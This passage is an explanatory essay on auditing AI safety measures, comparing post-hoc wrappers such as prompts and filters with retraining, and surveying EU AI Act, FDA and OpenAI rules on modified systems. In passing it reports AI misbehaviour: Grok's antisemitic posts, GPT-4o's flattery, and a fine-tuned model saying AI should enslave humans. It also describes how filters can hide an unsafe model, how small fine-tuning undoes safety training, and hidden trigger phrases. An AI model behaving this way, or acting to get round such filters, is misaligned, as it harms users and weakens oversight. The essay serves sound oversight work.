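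Logs also make updates easier to review. If a developer runs a new classifier on 100,000 old exchanges and the verdict changes on 40, an auditor can read all 40. After fine-tuning, the model would probably word most of the 100,000 answers differently, and the auditor would have to work out which differences matter.

Faults in a prompt can also be easier to trace than faults introduced by training. xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts to a specific code change, though that may not have been the whole cause. OpenAI could say only that a new reward had probably helped make GPT-4o too flattering.

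### Checking a prompt sentence by sentence

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith, in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models* (2026), describe a way to measure what each sentence in a prompt contributes to safety. For a given request, they write one reply that follows the policy, y*, and one that breaks it, y. They then calculate how much more likely the model finds the safe reply, averaged over its tokens:

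M(x) = (1/|y*|) log p(y* | x) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x)

Here x is the prompt and |y| is the number of tokens in a reply. If the safe reply has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the unsafe one −1.5, the margin M is 0.5. The safe reply is then e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely per token.

The method tests each sentence in the prompt by deleting it and recalculating M, and tests each candidate sentence by adding it to a bare version of the prompt. It removes a sentence if deleting it raises M by more than 0.2, and adds one if adding it raises M by more than 0.15. It then recalculates M for the edited prompt and keeps the edits only if M has risen by at least 0.1.

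In one example, a user asks for the last four digits of a client's Social Security number. A sentence about urgency did the most to make the unsafe reply more likely, and an instruction to protect personal information did the most to prevent it. The researchers deleted the urgent sentence, added a policy statement and reinforced the existing protections, which raised M by 14.41. An auditor can read these edits and see a score before and after each one.

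The evidence that the edits make a model safer is weaker. Taken literally as a per-token average, a rise of 14.41 multiplies the odds of the safe reply by about 1.8 million per token, which is implausibly large. The figure may instead be a total for the whole reply. An auditor with the prompt, the two replies and the model could check which it is by repeating the calculation.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with five kinds of request and five rewordings of each. The margin rose for all five kinds, but the method discards any edit that doesn't raise the margin, so the margin could hardly have fallen. The researchers also reran the whole procedure for each rewording, so the results don't show that a prompt repaired for one request works for another.

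The margin is also based on two scripted replies, so it could miss a model revealing the digits in other words. It does not measure usefulness, so the method might delete a sentence that the prompt needs for its ordinary purpose. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the margin as an aid to human judgment.

They also found that one instruction slightly improved safety as part of the full prompt but reduced it when added to the bare prompt. Even a single sentence can therefore have effects that an auditor can't predict by reading it.

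### What an audit of the wrapper can miss

Larger components interact as well. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first system's maker retrains it on newer patients, and it becomes more accurate. But the alarm's makers tested it with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed it and its own records look normal. Similarly, a filter calibrated on one model's answers may misjudge the next model's answers.

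A trained classifier is also opaque. An auditor can read the rules its developers used to write the training examples, but can't see what the classifier learned from those examples. Even a guard model that is given a policy before each verdict may often ignore it, as DynaGuard-8B did.

A provider can change a wrapper without announcing it. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August, so tests run in July and September measured different systems with the same name. Anthropic published that change, but it had originally planned to hide its limits on help with AI research. Because Fable 5 passes flagged requests to another model, an auditor also has to know which model wrote each answer.

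Outsiders can try to detect changes by regularly sending the system a sample of requests. If they require a difference of at least two standard errors to conclude that something has changed, they would need about 770 requests in each sample to detect a fall in the share blocked from 5% to 3%, and about 31,000 to detect a fall from 0.05% to 0.02%.

Finally, a system can test well even if the model inside it is unsafe. Suppose one request in 10,000 gets a harmful answer. The model might produce harmful answers to 1% of requests, with a filter catching 99% of them, or to 0.02% of requests, with a filter catching half. The two systems look equally safe, but if somebody removes or bypasses the filter, the first will give 50 times as many harmful answers as the second. An auditor therefore needs results with the post-hoc correction switched off as well as on. Anthropic's system cards report results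 both with and without the claude.ai system prompt.

### What retraining offers an auditor

After retraining, an auditor has a fixed set of weights to examine. The developer can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the weights file, so that anyone with a copy can check that it matches. Tests of the bare model are relevant to every product that uses those weights, although each product still needs its own tests. A developer who uses post-hoc correction can also publish hashes, but needs one for every component that affects the answers, such as a classifier or a prompt.

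Retraining can leave a record of its data too. An auditor can look for gaps in a set of example refusals, or check which documents a filter removed before pretraining. But good documentation doesn't reveal everything a model will learn. Someone who inspected the insecure code used to fine-tune GPT-4o could have found the security holes, but probably wouldn't have predicted that the model would start saying AI should enslave humans.

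An auditor can find out what training changed by comparing the new model with the old one or, better, with a copy trained the same way but without the safety measure. O'Brien and colleagues had such copies, so they could attribute the missing biology knowledge to their filter. Few developers could afford to train a second copy of a frontier model just for comparison.

Interpretability tests examine what a model's activations and weights represent. They can find weaknesses that questioning the model can miss, such as safety training that affects only the first few words of an answer. They can also locate a direction in the activations linked to misbehaviour and check whether removing it reduces the misbehaviour. However, no existing test can list everything a model has learned, including any secret phrase that makes it misbehave.

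A post-hoc filter's log is usually the best evidence of why a product blocked a request. To learn what the model would do without the filter, an auditor has to test the model itself.

### When EU law treats a changed system as new

The EU's AI Act has its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets standards for matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

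*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider had "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

This definition covers the whole system and doesn't mention weights, so adding or removing a wrapper can trigger a new assessment. If a provider relied on a filter to show that its system was robust, an unplanned decision to remove the filter would very probably count. Adding a filter could also count, for example if it made a hiring tool less accurate for one group of applicants. Retraining that the provider had planned and assessed in advance would not count. The explanatory text in *Recital 128* is slightly broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance,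 and gives a new operating system as an example.

Schnurr wants official guidelines to name changes to filters, guardrails and safety thresholds, alongside fine-tuning and other changes to the model. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. One difficult case is an employer that uses the vendor's settings to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk to applicants may change. Providers can reduce the number of later reviews by anticipating many changes in the initial assessment.

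According to *Article 43* in the Commission's edition, providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and education, so a new assessment doesn't always involve an outside auditor. A company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over these duties.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the definition of substantial modification unchanged but postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) by the law firm White & Case.

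Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Neither the exemption nor its explanatory recital specifies whether adding a filter counts as a significant change. A provider could therefore have a reason not to change an old system, even when the change would make it safer.

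The amendment also requires the original provider to help companies that take over as providers by giving them technical documentation, telling them about known failures and letting them test the system. This doesn't apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

Ordinary chatbots and image generators are not usually high-risk, but their legality can still depend on a wrapper. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training and content filters among the possible safeguards. A company that removed its only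 effective filter could therefore make its product illegal to supply without changing the model.

### Measuring a modification by its computing power

A separate EU rule covers who is responsible for a modified general-purpose model, such as a large language model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took, the cutoff is a third of a fixed threshold instead.

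A wrapper can't trigger this rule, because it doesn't modify the model. Most fine-tuning can't either. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs

6 × 8×10⁹ × 15×10¹² = 7.2×10²³ operations.

A third of that is 2.4×10²³ operations. Fine-tuning the same model for ten passes over 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 2.4×10¹⁶, ten million times less. Yet Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama 2's safety training with only 100 harmful examples. The rule means small companies don't have to document somebody else's model, but it is a poor guide to which changes need a safety review. A company below the threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system under the other rules.

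### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, makers of medical devices normally need a new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress removed this requirement for changes that the FDA has already authorised in a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

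For example, a company might plan to retrain software that detects strokes on brain scans every three months. It could promise to release a new version only if it finds at least 92% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans and its detection rate doesn't fall by more than two percentage points for any age group. A version that found 93% overall but dropped from 91% to 87% for patients over 80 would fail. The auditor can check each version against a standard the company set before it knew the result, which makes a bad result harder to excuse afterwards.

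The FDA also looks at the device's software as a whole. In its 2017 guidance on software changes, it tells manufacturers to consider whether a change adds or alters a measure that controls a risk of significant harm. Adding or removing a wrapper that controls such a risk can therefore require a new submission, unless an authorised plan already covers the change. A manufacturer could write such a plan for adjusting a filter's threshold as well as for retraining the model.

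### OpenAI's rule for its own reports

Developers set some of the rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers its most capable models. For those subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update a model's safety report if it has reason to believe that a change has "materially undermined" its grounds for accepting the model's risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

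The examples don't include changes to safeguards. But OpenAI considers safeguards when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it records the conditions under which that decision might no longer hold. Removing a classifier that the decision depended on should lead to a new assessment and a revised report. But OpenAI makes that judgment itself, and outsiders may not know that the classifier has been removed.

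OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It sees no need for an update if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. Adding a filter would therefore rarely require a new report.
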